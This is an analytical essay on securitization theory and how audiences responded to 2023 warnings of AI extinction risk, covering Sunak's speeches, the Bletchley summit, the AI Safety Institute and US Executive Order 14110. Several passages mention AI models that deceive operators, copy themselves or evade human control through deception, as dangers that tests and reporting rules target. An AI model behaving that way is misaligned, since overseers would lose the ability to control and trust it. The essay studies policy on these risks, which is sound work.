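In 2005 Thierry Balzacq divided the support that leaders seek into two kinds. Formal support is authorization by a body with the legal power to grant the measure, such as a legislature. Moral support is agreement from people who lend legitimacy but cannot authorize anything, such as the public. A government planning a war would like both, but Balzacq thought it could manage without some of the moral support. He wrote that states "can do without the UN Security Council" but need their legislatures.

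Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 is the usual example. Paul Roe found that Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but won the vote in Parliament, and Britain went to war. *'Securitization' revisited* concludes that researchers should look for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent allows someone to act.

The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because British ministers can legally send troops to war without Parliament's consent. Strictly speaking, then, Parliament gave Blair only moral support. But he held the vote for political reasons and needed to win it, since losing would probably have ended his premiership.

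Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, offer categories that fit such cases better. The legal audience is the body whose approval a state's rules require. The political audience is a body whose approval the speaker or the legal audience considers essential, even though the law does not require it. The same threat can therefore have different audiences under different leaders. In 1981 the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin ordered an Iraqi nuclear reactor destroyed without telling Washington in advance. In 2007 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert attacked a Syrian reactor only once he was satisfied that President George W. Bush would not object.

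Wertman and Kaunert's fullest example is Austria-Hungary in July 1914. The foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, and the chief of staff, Franz Conrad, argued that Serbia threatened the empire's existence. Only Emperor Franz Joseph could declare war, which made him the legal audience. But he insisted on support from Germany and from the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, although the constitution required neither. Germany promised its backing on 6 July. Tisza held out until he heard of this promise and of evidence that Serbs were involved in the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and he still wanted an ultimatum sent first. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. The empire had fifty million inhabitants, but the men who wanted war had to persuade only the emperor, Tisza and the German leadership.

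The relevant bodies also vary by country. In 1990 King Fahd of Saudi Arabia needed a fatwa, or religious ruling, before he could admit half a million American soldiers. A researcher who looked only for a parliamentary vote would have missed the religious scholars whose approval he needed.

This approach has two drawbacks. First, a political audience exists partly in a leader's mind, so identifying it requires evidence of what the leader believed, which often appears only in memoirs and archives. Second, Wertman and Kaunert count a lack of objection as support. That makes sense for Olmert, who had a specific attack in mind and wanted to know whether Washington would oppose it. But that standard is much too lenient for the extinction statement, which gave people little to object to.

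### Ministers, specialists and the public

Audiences also differ in what persuades them. In 2008 the political scientist Mark Salter distinguished four settings for security claims: elite, technocratic, scientific and popular. Each has its own rules about who may speak and what counts as a good argument. A minister may respond to political risk, an official to the limits of their mandate, and a scientist to data, so the same claim can succeed in one setting and fail in another.

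Salter later applied this scheme to Total Information Awareness, a programme the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched in 2002. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), it was meant to detect terrorist plots by searching huge collections of everyday records, such as visa applications, car rentals, and air ticket and chemical purchases. Some of the September 2001 hijackers had taken flying lessons and bought one-way tickets with cash, and the programme's managers hoped software could connect such facts before an attack.

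Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, DARPA and a review committee all supported the programme. In Salter's terms, it had succeeded with the elite, technocratic and scientific audiences. But it alarmed defenders of privacy. In May 2003 the Pentagon promised to protect civil liberties and changed "Total" in the programme's name to "Terrorism", but this did not satisfy the critics (Brookings 2016). The Senate, which Salter treats as the popular audience, rejected the programme, and that September Congress cut off its funding and closed the office that ran it.

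Salter argues that the programme failed because one of the four audiences, the Senate, refused to accept it. But the Senate was also the only one of the four with a say over the budget, so Balzacq's distinction between formal and moral support explains the outcome at least as well, without reference to settings.

The refusal was also only partial. The ban exempted some foreign intelligence tools described in a classified annex. The National Research Council reports that much of the research moved to a group that works mainly for the National Security Agency and continued under new project names, often under the same contracts. But the research into protecting privacy lost its funding.

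An audience can accept that a threat is real but reject the proposed remedy. After the attacks of 2001, Canada created a national authority to screen air passengers. In 2005 and 2006, the authority asked for access to intelligence and a larger role in counter-terrorism. An expert panel and the transport minister agreed that terrorists threatened aviation, but they refused the extra powers. Salter therefore treats success as a matter of degree, and asks separately whether an audience accepts the threat, accepts the solution and grants new powers.

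Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert, in *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* (2010), borrow their categories from John Kingdon's account of how governments adopt policies. Kingdon describes three streams. In the problem stream, a speaker has to convince other decision-makers that something needs attention. In the policy stream, specialists and officials judge whether a proposal would work. The politics stream contains the public mood, pressure groups and election results. *'Securitization' revisited*, which Léonard co-wrote, says Kingdon's model has an advantage over Salter's scheme because it connects the audiences to one another and to policymaking.

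Their example is a British proposal of 2003 to process asylum seekers in transit centres outside the European Union. According to Wertman and Kaunert, it failed because the government did not persuade other ministers and political elites, the asylum specialists in its own circles, or the other EU governments and much of the European public. Since none of these audiences was persuaded, the case cannot show which refusal mattered most. Total Information Awareness is more informative on that point because most of its audiences accepted it.

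### Active audiences, or none at all

Côté (2015), in *Social Securitization Theory*, reviewed 32 empirical studies of securitization and concluded that audiences help to define the threat and choose the policy, a much larger role than the one-time verdict that all these accounts can suggest. Côté's *Agents without agency*, published the following year, develops this argument into a theory of the audience as an active party.

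Tisza was active in this sense because he changed the plan by demanding an ultimatum. The Israeli government was also active in 1967. When the army proposed a pre-emptive attack on Egypt, ministers agreed that the Egyptian build-up threatened Israel's existence but refused to go to war without American support. They then had to persuade Washington, so they went from being the army's audience to being securitizing actors. Wertman and Kaunert call this double role "positional duality".

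If Côté is right, an audience's response often can't be accurately described as a simple yes or no. When Senator Hawley answered Altman's call for a licensing agency by proposing lawsuits, he revised the proposal rather than accepting or rejecting it.

Rita Floyd would drop the audience from the analysis, calling it "a normative concept in analytical disguise". In her view, Wæver put audiences into the theory because he thinks leaders ought to win consent before they break ordinary rules, not because he found them by observing how security policy is made. Floyd also builds on Balzacq's point that securitization cannot both be complete once the words are spoken and depend on what listeners do afterwards.

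Côté replies that Floyd reads the Copenhagen School selectively, and Wertman and Kaunert agree. This is a fair point about the texts, since the 1998 book plainly requires acceptance. But it does not answer her claim about politics, because governments may manage without the acceptance that the theory requires. The theory's defenders also still disagree about the issue. Vuori sides with Wæver in treating securitization as primarily a speech act.

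Secret measures are the best evidence for Floyd's view, because the public cannot consent to something it has never heard of. Wertman and Kaunert respond that even secret measures require convincing someone. The work that continued after Total Information Awareness ended supports them up to a point, since Congress itself wrote the exemption for intelligence work. But approval by a few legislators with access to a classified annex falls far short of the open consent Wæver seems to have had in mind.

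Floyd's objection is strongest when the speaker already has the power to act. A president with emergency powers may need to persuade almost no one. Hinton, Bengio and the organizers of the open letters could not halt any training run, and a company head could halt only his own company's. They had to persuade others, so an analysis of their warnings must include the audience.

### Four questions for any audience

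Acceptance has to cover both the threat and the measure. The grammar of security adds a claim to priority, and Balzacq's formal support adds legal power. Together they give four questions:

1. Does the audience accept that the threat is existential?
2. Does it give the threat priority?
3. Does it back an exceptional measure?
4. Can it authorize one?

The best evidence that an audience accepts the threat is its own words, but agreeing that AI carries "risks" is not enough. An audience shows that it treats the threat as a priority by giving up something for it, such as money, time or another aim. Support for exceptional measures counts only if the audience backs a particular measure. Whether the audience can authorize that measure is a legal question that a researcher can usually look up before anyone has spoken.

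Suppose the chief plant scientist of an island country announces that a fungus will destroy rice, the only staple crop, within two years, and that most of the population will starve. She asks the government to burn every field in the northern province immediately, without compensation or a right of appeal.

| Audience | Accepts the threat? | Gives it priority? | Backs the burning? | Can authorize it? |
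|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes, 70% in a poll | No, hospitals and housing come first | No | No |
| Agriculture minister | Yes | Yes, she moves half her staff to the problem | Yes | No |
| Parliament | Yes, in a unanimous resolution | Yes, it clears a week for debate | No, it pays for research and inspections | Yes |

The whole country agrees with the scientist that the fungus is deadly, yet nobody has securitized it. The minister wants to burn the fields but has no power to order it, and parliament, which has that power, does not want to. The scientist therefore needs a different argument for each of them. Parliament already believes the fungus is deadly, so she has to convince its members that inspections will not work.

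### Who can act for humanity?

Now suppose the spores blow in from a neighbouring island. Even if Parliament burns every field it governs, the rice will still die unless the other island's parliament burns its fields too.

Anyone who speaks for humanity lacks a single legal audience, because a legal audience gets its power from the rules of a particular state. A treaty binds only the states that join it. The UN Security Council comes closest, since it can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Formal support for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI models would therefore have to come from several governments, each of which controls mainly the laboratories on its own territory.

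Each government can also make its consent depend on the others, as Franz Joseph did with Germany and Israel did with the United States. Governments then become political audiences for one another. If the United States and China will each stop only when the other does, both could fully accept the threat and still not act.

*'Securitization' revisited* criticizes Buzan and Wæver's view that audiences on this scale are very hard to find, because a failed move is hard to recognize using a theory that doesn't identify the audience. The practical solution is to ask the four questions of particular listeners instead of looking for humanity's audience. In 2023 the main listeners were the British prime minister, the US government, the members of the UN Security Council, the Chinese leadership and the public, including the warnings' critics.

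### The same words for different things

The answers are hard to compare because governments may use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang argue that the European Union, the United States and China do this when they write about AI safety.

To map which words go together, they moved a window 15 words wide through each set of policy texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then scored each pair of words, x and y, by how far their meetings exceeded chance:

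score = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. If two words each appeared in 10% of windows, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appeared together in 5%, they would score about 0.54.

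Guo and Zhang also measured each term's influence in the network, which is high when the term is linked to other well-connected terms. They take the influential terms as a sign of how each government would put its policy into practice.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words closest to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |
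| Among the most influential terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| How the texts treat AI, in Guo and Zhang's reading | A product to certify | A system to make more reliable | Infrastructure to keep in line with social order |

They call this condition "structural incommensurability". Officials can read each other's documents and agree on principles, but the word "safety" leads to certification in Europe and to filing, grading and content labelling in China.

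The European result is solid, since "health" occurs 83 times, usually close to "safety". The American result is very weak. Guo and Zhang record 15 windows each for "robustness" and "reliability", and a word that occurs once falls inside 15 successive windows. Each word therefore seems to occur only once in the American texts, so the claim that Americans understand safety as an engineering matter may rest on a sentence or two. "Finance", one of the most influential American terms, occurs six times.

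The kinds of text compared may also explain some of the contrast. The European collection includes the AI Act, a law about placing products on the market, which was bound to discuss health and certification. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese texts would tend to combine the two whatever the government's intentions. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

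The conclusion that technical adjustments cannot bring the three systems into line goes too far, because governments can back the same measure for different reasons. If one state signs a ban on nuclear tests to protect its people from fallout and another signs it to stop its rivals from catching up, the ban will still work.

But the warning about apparent agreement holds even if the American figures are worthless. Summits such as the one at Bletchley Park gave the impression of a growing consensus on AI safety, but a shared text shows only that its signatories accept the wording, not that they accept the same threat. None of the words closest to "safety" in the three collections concerns human survival. An official who signs a statement on AI safety may be thinking of a faulty medical device or forbidden text.

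## How the British prime minister took up the warning

Rishi Sunak began 2023 as part of the audience for warnings about AI, and by October he was repeating one of them in a speech. He seems to fit what Wertman and Kaunert call "positional duality", in which an audience becomes a securitizing actor. The Israeli ministers they describe, however, accepted in 1967 that their country's existence was threatened and then sought American support for a war, while Sunak passed on a warning about human extinction and asked for a statement, a panel of experts and a testing institute.

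### From the white paper to the summit announcement

Sunak's government had a policy on AI before the warnings attracted attention. On 29 March, as newspapers were reporting the pause letter, ministers presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK Government, 2023) to Parliament. It left AI to existing regulators, who would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, without a new law. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote that legislating too early could place "undue burdens on businesses". The government expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but only if the voluntary system fell short.

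In the white paper's box on risk assessment, the government had already given "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" as an example of a high-impact but low-probability risk that a central team would monitor. It also said there that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". The government was thus treating existential risk as a matter of ordinary politics.

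The spring warnings made the subject much more prominent. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) carried their joint statement. They said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The word "discussed" does not commit any of them to a view. The company heads also agreed to work with a new government AI taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding.

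Six days later the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters that reports of an existential risk would worry people and said, "I want them to be reassured". This differs from the usual aim of a securitizing actor, which is to make an audience more alarmed.

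Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the experts' warning of the week before as part of the background and quoted Hassabis and Amodei in support of the plan. It also promoted Britain's AI industry, with its 50,000 jobs, and reported that the American company Palantir would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development.

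Five days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak told entrepreneurs that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". He said he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and announced that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. Someone then asked whether he himself believed in an existential risk. Hughes (2023) reported in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* that he talked about jobs and misuse before mentioning "very significant risks that some would call existential", which he found "obviously concerning". Two weeks after the extinction statement, Sunak was organizing an international summit on the danger, but he still presented it as other people's assessment.

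### The speech of 26 October

Sunak gave his main speech on the subject at the Royal Society, six days before the summit opened. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he contrasted the "easy speech", about AI's opportunities, with the "right speech", about its dangers. He began with chemical and biological weapons, moved on to terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and finished with the loss of human control over AI, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then read out the extinction statement in full.

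Immediately afterwards he said that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". The words "right now" leave open the possibility that people should lose sleep over it later. He said that he did not want to be alarmist and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he added that the consequences would be "incredibly serious", and that when so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning, leaders had a responsibility to take it seriously "and to act".

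He proposed modest action. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, calling this "a point of principle". He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said he would propose an international panel of experts inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. To support growth, he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computing, although neither sum was for AI alone.

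The speech could reasonably be called a securitizing move. In prepared remarks, a head of government told the country that humanity might lose control of a technology, and quoted a sentence that listed the danger alongside nuclear war. The speech might also meet the 1998 book's looser test, which is whether a move creates a platform for justifying emergency measures, since a later prime minister who wanted to stop a training run could cite it.

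But Sunak had that platform himself and declined to use it. He presented the existential threat with heavy hedging, largely in other people's words, and rejected even ordinary legislation for the time being. He also argued that the government should learn more before it made laws, which reversed the usual grammar of security, in which delay is fatal. Although he endorsed the warning, his speech was not a securitizing move, even a hedged one, because he did not ask for anything exceptional.

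Sunak called publishing the government's analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, a "highly unusual step". This was the closest thing to an exceptional act in the speech, but it made information public, whereas exceptional measures in liberal states more often involve secrecy.

That analysis also helps explain why he kept reassuring people. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023) quotes the government's discussion paper, which identifies the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits. On this view, public fear is part of the danger. Sunak promised his listeners "peace of mind" three times, probably to protect the AI industry from panic as well as the public from AI.

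Listeners took different messages from Sunak's speech. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) reported the extinction statement as though Sunak had made the claim himself. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) thought the nickname "Dr Doom" suited him at certain points in the speech. The CBI (2023), a business lobby, instead welcomed his confirmation that Britain would not rush to regulate.

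Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Sunak's messaging "faltered slightly" because he struggled to balance a probably remote existential threat against AI's benefits and its practical risks. He thought US Vice President Kamala Harris managed the tension better in her London speech the following week. Yet the ambiguity may also have helped Sunak, who needed a danger large enough to bring governments to Bletchley Park but not so large that people would ask why he was not legislating.

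At the summit he went slightly further. Quartz reported him as saying there was a case to believe that AI may pose "a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war". This time he was speaking for himself, and "on a scale like" is a stronger comparison than the extinction statement's "alongside", though "a case to believe" and "may" weaken the claim.

### Office, expertise and the power to convene

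As prime minister, Sunak had an authority that Hinton and Altman lacked. In the October speech he said that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He argued that the companies should therefore not be left to "mark their own homework". This was a strong argument for public testing of AI, but his office gave him no special knowledge of whether AI might escape control.

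The prime minister relied on the authority of experts. He described the signatories of the extinction statement as "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts" and gave particular weight to the developers among them. This was somewhat circular, because the heads of three companies had discussed existential threats with him in May and signed the statement six days later, and he then cited them in his speech as a reason for the government to act. One of them, Hassabis, was also a government adviser on AI, according to Hughes.

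The circle does not make the warning wrong, and scientists with no company to protect had also signed it. But Sunak stressed the signatories whose motives were easiest to question. He also depended on their goodwill, because he presented the companies' "privileged access" agreement with Britain as a national advantage.

Sunak's ability to convene a summit on AI was uncertain until the guests arrived. On the day of the speech, Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, doubted whether Britain could lead on AI when the United States, the EU and China were all larger players, and whether Sunak, near the end of his term, had the political stature to do it. Harris had confirmed only that day that she would attend. Gill nevertheless thought Sunak should be taken at his word about the importance of the issue, since the summit was unlikely to win votes.

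Government attendance was high enough to settle some of these doubts. Martin thought it "something of a coup" for Sunak that the world had let Britain take the lead on AI safety. He also credited Sunak with "a very big call" in inviting China, and assumed that Britain had obtained American consent to do so.

### What the Bletchley summit produced

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part in the summit on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Some campaigners were angry about who had not been invited. The main agreement was the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists 28 countries, including China, and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

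The governments began the Declaration with AI's "enormous global opportunities". They then recognized "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the capabilities of the most advanced models. They named misuse and loss of control as possible causes and said they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not use the words "existential" or "extinction". A catastrophe can kill many people without threatening humanity's survival, so the governments accepted a smaller claim than the one Sunak had read out a week earlier.

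They were also careful about urgency, and described only a deeper understanding of the risks and of ways to address them as "especially urgent". They "resolved" to cooperate and "encouraged" developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. None of this was legally binding. They agreed that countries should consider the importance of "a pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which closely resembles the language of the British white paper. The agreed text reflected Sunak's existing policy more than it reflected the extinction warning.

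A session on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, came closest to proposing an exceptional measure. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records the session's conclusion that it might be suitable to consider tighter restrictions on, or "potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development". Britain published this as chair of the summit and noted that it was not a statement of British policy.

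Some participants also suggested that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, much as the pause letter had demanded. Others wanted to make voluntary commitments legally binding. The summit left these ideas for later meetings in South Korea and France.

Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found the delegates fairly calm about existential risk. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, he contrasts a year of prominent "AI doomsayers" with the view at Bletchley that current systems "do not present an existential risk". That is accurate for current systems, but the participants in Teo's session also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. The signatories of the extinction statement were worried mainly about future systems, so the finding about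 current ones contradicts very little of what they believed.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not in this group. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. *Safety Testing* is worded more cautiously. In it, governments recognized an "increasing role" in seeing that outside testing happened and said they would "plan to" work together on methods. No company agreed to withhold a model that failed a test, and governments gained no power to require it.

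Sunak then said that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity", a bolder claim than any in his October speech. He made humanity the referent object and suggested that its rescue had begun, though the two days of talks had produced no binding commitments.

The AI Safety Institute was the most lasting British result. It took over the work of the taskforce that Sunak had discussed with the company heads in May. Its mission, according to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test advanced systems, carry out safety research and share information. The planned tests covered misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control, including whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself. Donelan supported the project by quoting the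 wartime codebreaker I. J. Good's remark that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

The institute had no power to act on what it found. Its founding paper says it is "not a regulator", gives it no responsibility for release decisions and rules out certifying any system as safe. Still, the government did more than repeat a warning when it paid people to look for signs of loss of control. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the British institute and its new American counterpart among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

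The participating countries also supported a report on the science of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, that would summarize research without recommending policy. Gill had written that the gamble would pay off if Britain was at the centre of a scientific network of this kind in three years' time. Bengio was still launching editions of the report in 2026, so the gamble paid off at least in part.

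Martin and Frank both judged the summit a success on balance. Frank called it a "substantive contribution" to global AI governance. Martin thought it "very well executed", though "more a conference than a summit", and said it had started a conversation that nobody had when engineers were building the internet. These verdicts are fair, because a summit can succeed as diplomacy without anyone agreeing to emergency measures.

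Martin also thought that dwelling on extinction could do harm. He recalled that governments had once warned in good faith of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". The attack never came, and in his view the warnings drew attention away from ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data every day. One false alarm is weak evidence that another warning is false, but it shows that securitizing the wrong danger does harm. Supporters of emergency measures for AI need to weigh that harm against the harm of waiting.

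### What the government and Parliament accepted

Only a small part of Parliament had examined the danger closely. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published its view in *The governance of artificial intelligence* on 31 August 2023. The report listed twelve challenges, beginning with bias and privacy and ending with "the Existential challenge". The MPs attributed this fear to "some people" and wrote that if such a threat was possible, governance needed to protect national security. They also warned against treating AI as "a form of magic" or as something that creates machines capable of improving themselves.

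Yet these sceptical MPs wanted more law than Sunak did. They feared that the EU and the United States would otherwise set the rules, so they asked for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned legislation. When the summit closed, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, praised Britain's convening power but called existential risk "just one of the 12 governance challenges". In the committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), he asked the government to deal with present problems as a priority.

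| Question | Sunak's government | Commons committee |
|---|---|---|
| Does it accept that the threat is existential? | As an unlikely possibility, with no cause for alarm yet | Only as something that some people believe |
| Does it give the threat priority? | To some extent, with a summit, a new institute and £100 million | No, it puts present harms first |
| Does it back an exceptional measure? | No | No, it asks for an ordinary bill |
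| Can it authorize one? | Sometimes, but a new legal power would normally need Parliament | No, only Parliament as a whole can |

Sunak took the risk of extinction more seriously than the MPs on the committee did, yet he wanted less legislation. Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence of belief in an existential threat.

The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill, so Parliament as a whole never had to decide whether the danger justified exceptional powers. It mostly learned of decisions after ministers had taken them. Donelan wrote to a House of Lords committee about the institute on the day it launched, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). The Commons received a written account of the summit a week after it ended, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

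Sunak had a Commons majority and could probably have passed a modest bill, so the lack of legislation reflects his own choice more than resistance from MPs. We therefore can't infer from it how MPs would have responded to a request for emergency powers. His plan needed very little from Parliament, but it needed the consent of the AI companies, because the institute had no legal power to make them hand over their models.

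## How the United States government responded

Sunak had to rely on the goodwill of AI companies, most of which were American. The US government could give those companies orders, and President Biden did so in October 2023, although his order was much milder than his remarks about it.

### From laughter to the White House meeting

On 30 March, just after newspapers reported the pause letter, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, voluntary principles from the previous October. The reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". The transcript kept by the American Presidency Project records laughter. Jean-Pierre called the line "pretty dramatic",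 repeated that the government had a "comprehensive process" and took another question.

Five weeks later, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*. In its account of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not mention human survival. The administration also announced $140 million for seven new research institutes, as Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* reports.

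The day after the extinction statement appeared on 30 May, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Kirby said that AI held both "promise" and "peril" and that "we're taking this extremely seriously". He did not say whether he thought AI could cause extinction.

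Jen Easterly, who led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was blunter. VOA's *Key US Official Calls for Tech Companies to 'Do Something' About AI* quotes her telling the signatories that "if you actually think that these capabilities can lead to extinction of humanity", then "let's come together and do something about it". She asked them to regulate themselves while the government worked on rules, and to think about how to slow down "so we don't cause an extinction event for humanity", as quoted in Nextgov's *AI and China are ‘defining challenges of our time,’ CISA director says* (2023).

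Easterly was already alarmed about AI before the statement. In April she had called it the most powerful technology of this century and compared it to nuclear weapons, according to Gizmodo's *America's Cyber Security Agency Picks Its First Head of AI*. But her reply shows how easily an audience can return responsibility for acting to the people who issued the warning. The signatories had not said what should be done or whom they were addressing. Easterly reasonably assumed that the company heads among them were best placed to act, and asked them for something close to the slowdown that Altman had rejected in the Senate two weeks earlier.

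### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July the White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models internally and with outside experts, share information about dangers, protect unreleased models from theft, reward people who report flaws, and help users recognize AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish their models' limits, to study harms such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

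The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) shows that officials had taken up part of the scientists' warning. It lists the capacity of models "to make copies of themselves" among the subjects for testing, alongside biological weapons, hacking and discrimination. Altman had suggested a test of this kind to the Senate in May.

The commitments that mention particular models applied only to future models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. This matched the companies' view that the serious danger lay ahead, and it meant they promised little about the products they were selling. The White House could not punish a company that broke its commitments. It called them "only a first step" and said managing the risks would require new laws. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures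 Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Apple joined in July 2024.

Biden told the company heads about the danger in May 2023, two months before *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, a film about a rogue AI, opened in American cinemas. Although the film may have made an impression on him, his earlier warning counts against Gizmodo's claim that he "got serious about the threat" after watching it.

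### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It covered civil rights, workers, consumers, privacy, immigration of skilled researchers and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2, which bears most directly on the warnings, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose a reporting duty on AI developers.

The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control "through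 means of deception or obfuscation". The last is the danger that Hinton and Bengio had been describing.

Companies had to give the government three kinds of information, through the Commerce Department:

1. Their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers.
2. Who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and how the company guarded them.
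3. The results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

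At the signing, Biden said that the order would make companies "prove that their most powerful systems are safe before allowing them to be used". He repeated the word "prove" for emphasis, according to *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023). He was describing something close to the licensing system that Altman had proposed, but Section 4.2 was only a disclosure rule. It did not set a standard of safety or give Commerce the power to block a release. It did not even clearly require companies to run tests in the interim, since a company that had run none had no results to report.

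### Which models fell under it

Biden let the Commerce Department decide which models the duty would cover. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Michael Frank of CSIS points to this as one of the few specific parts of a sprawling order.

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate a model's training computation:

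operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, released in July 2023, with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI and Google did not publish the figures for their newest models, so the last two rows of this table use outside estimates.

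| Model | Approximate operations | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3% |
| Llama 2, largest version (July 2023) | 8 × 10²³ | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20% |
| Gemini Ultra (announced December 2023) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% |

Almost certainly, no general-purpose model on the market in October 2023 met the threshold. The biological threshold was much closer to the amount of computation developers already used. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times that threshold.

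The threshold for clusters was similarly high, at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. It would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of the time, and probably nobody had a cluster that large in 2023.

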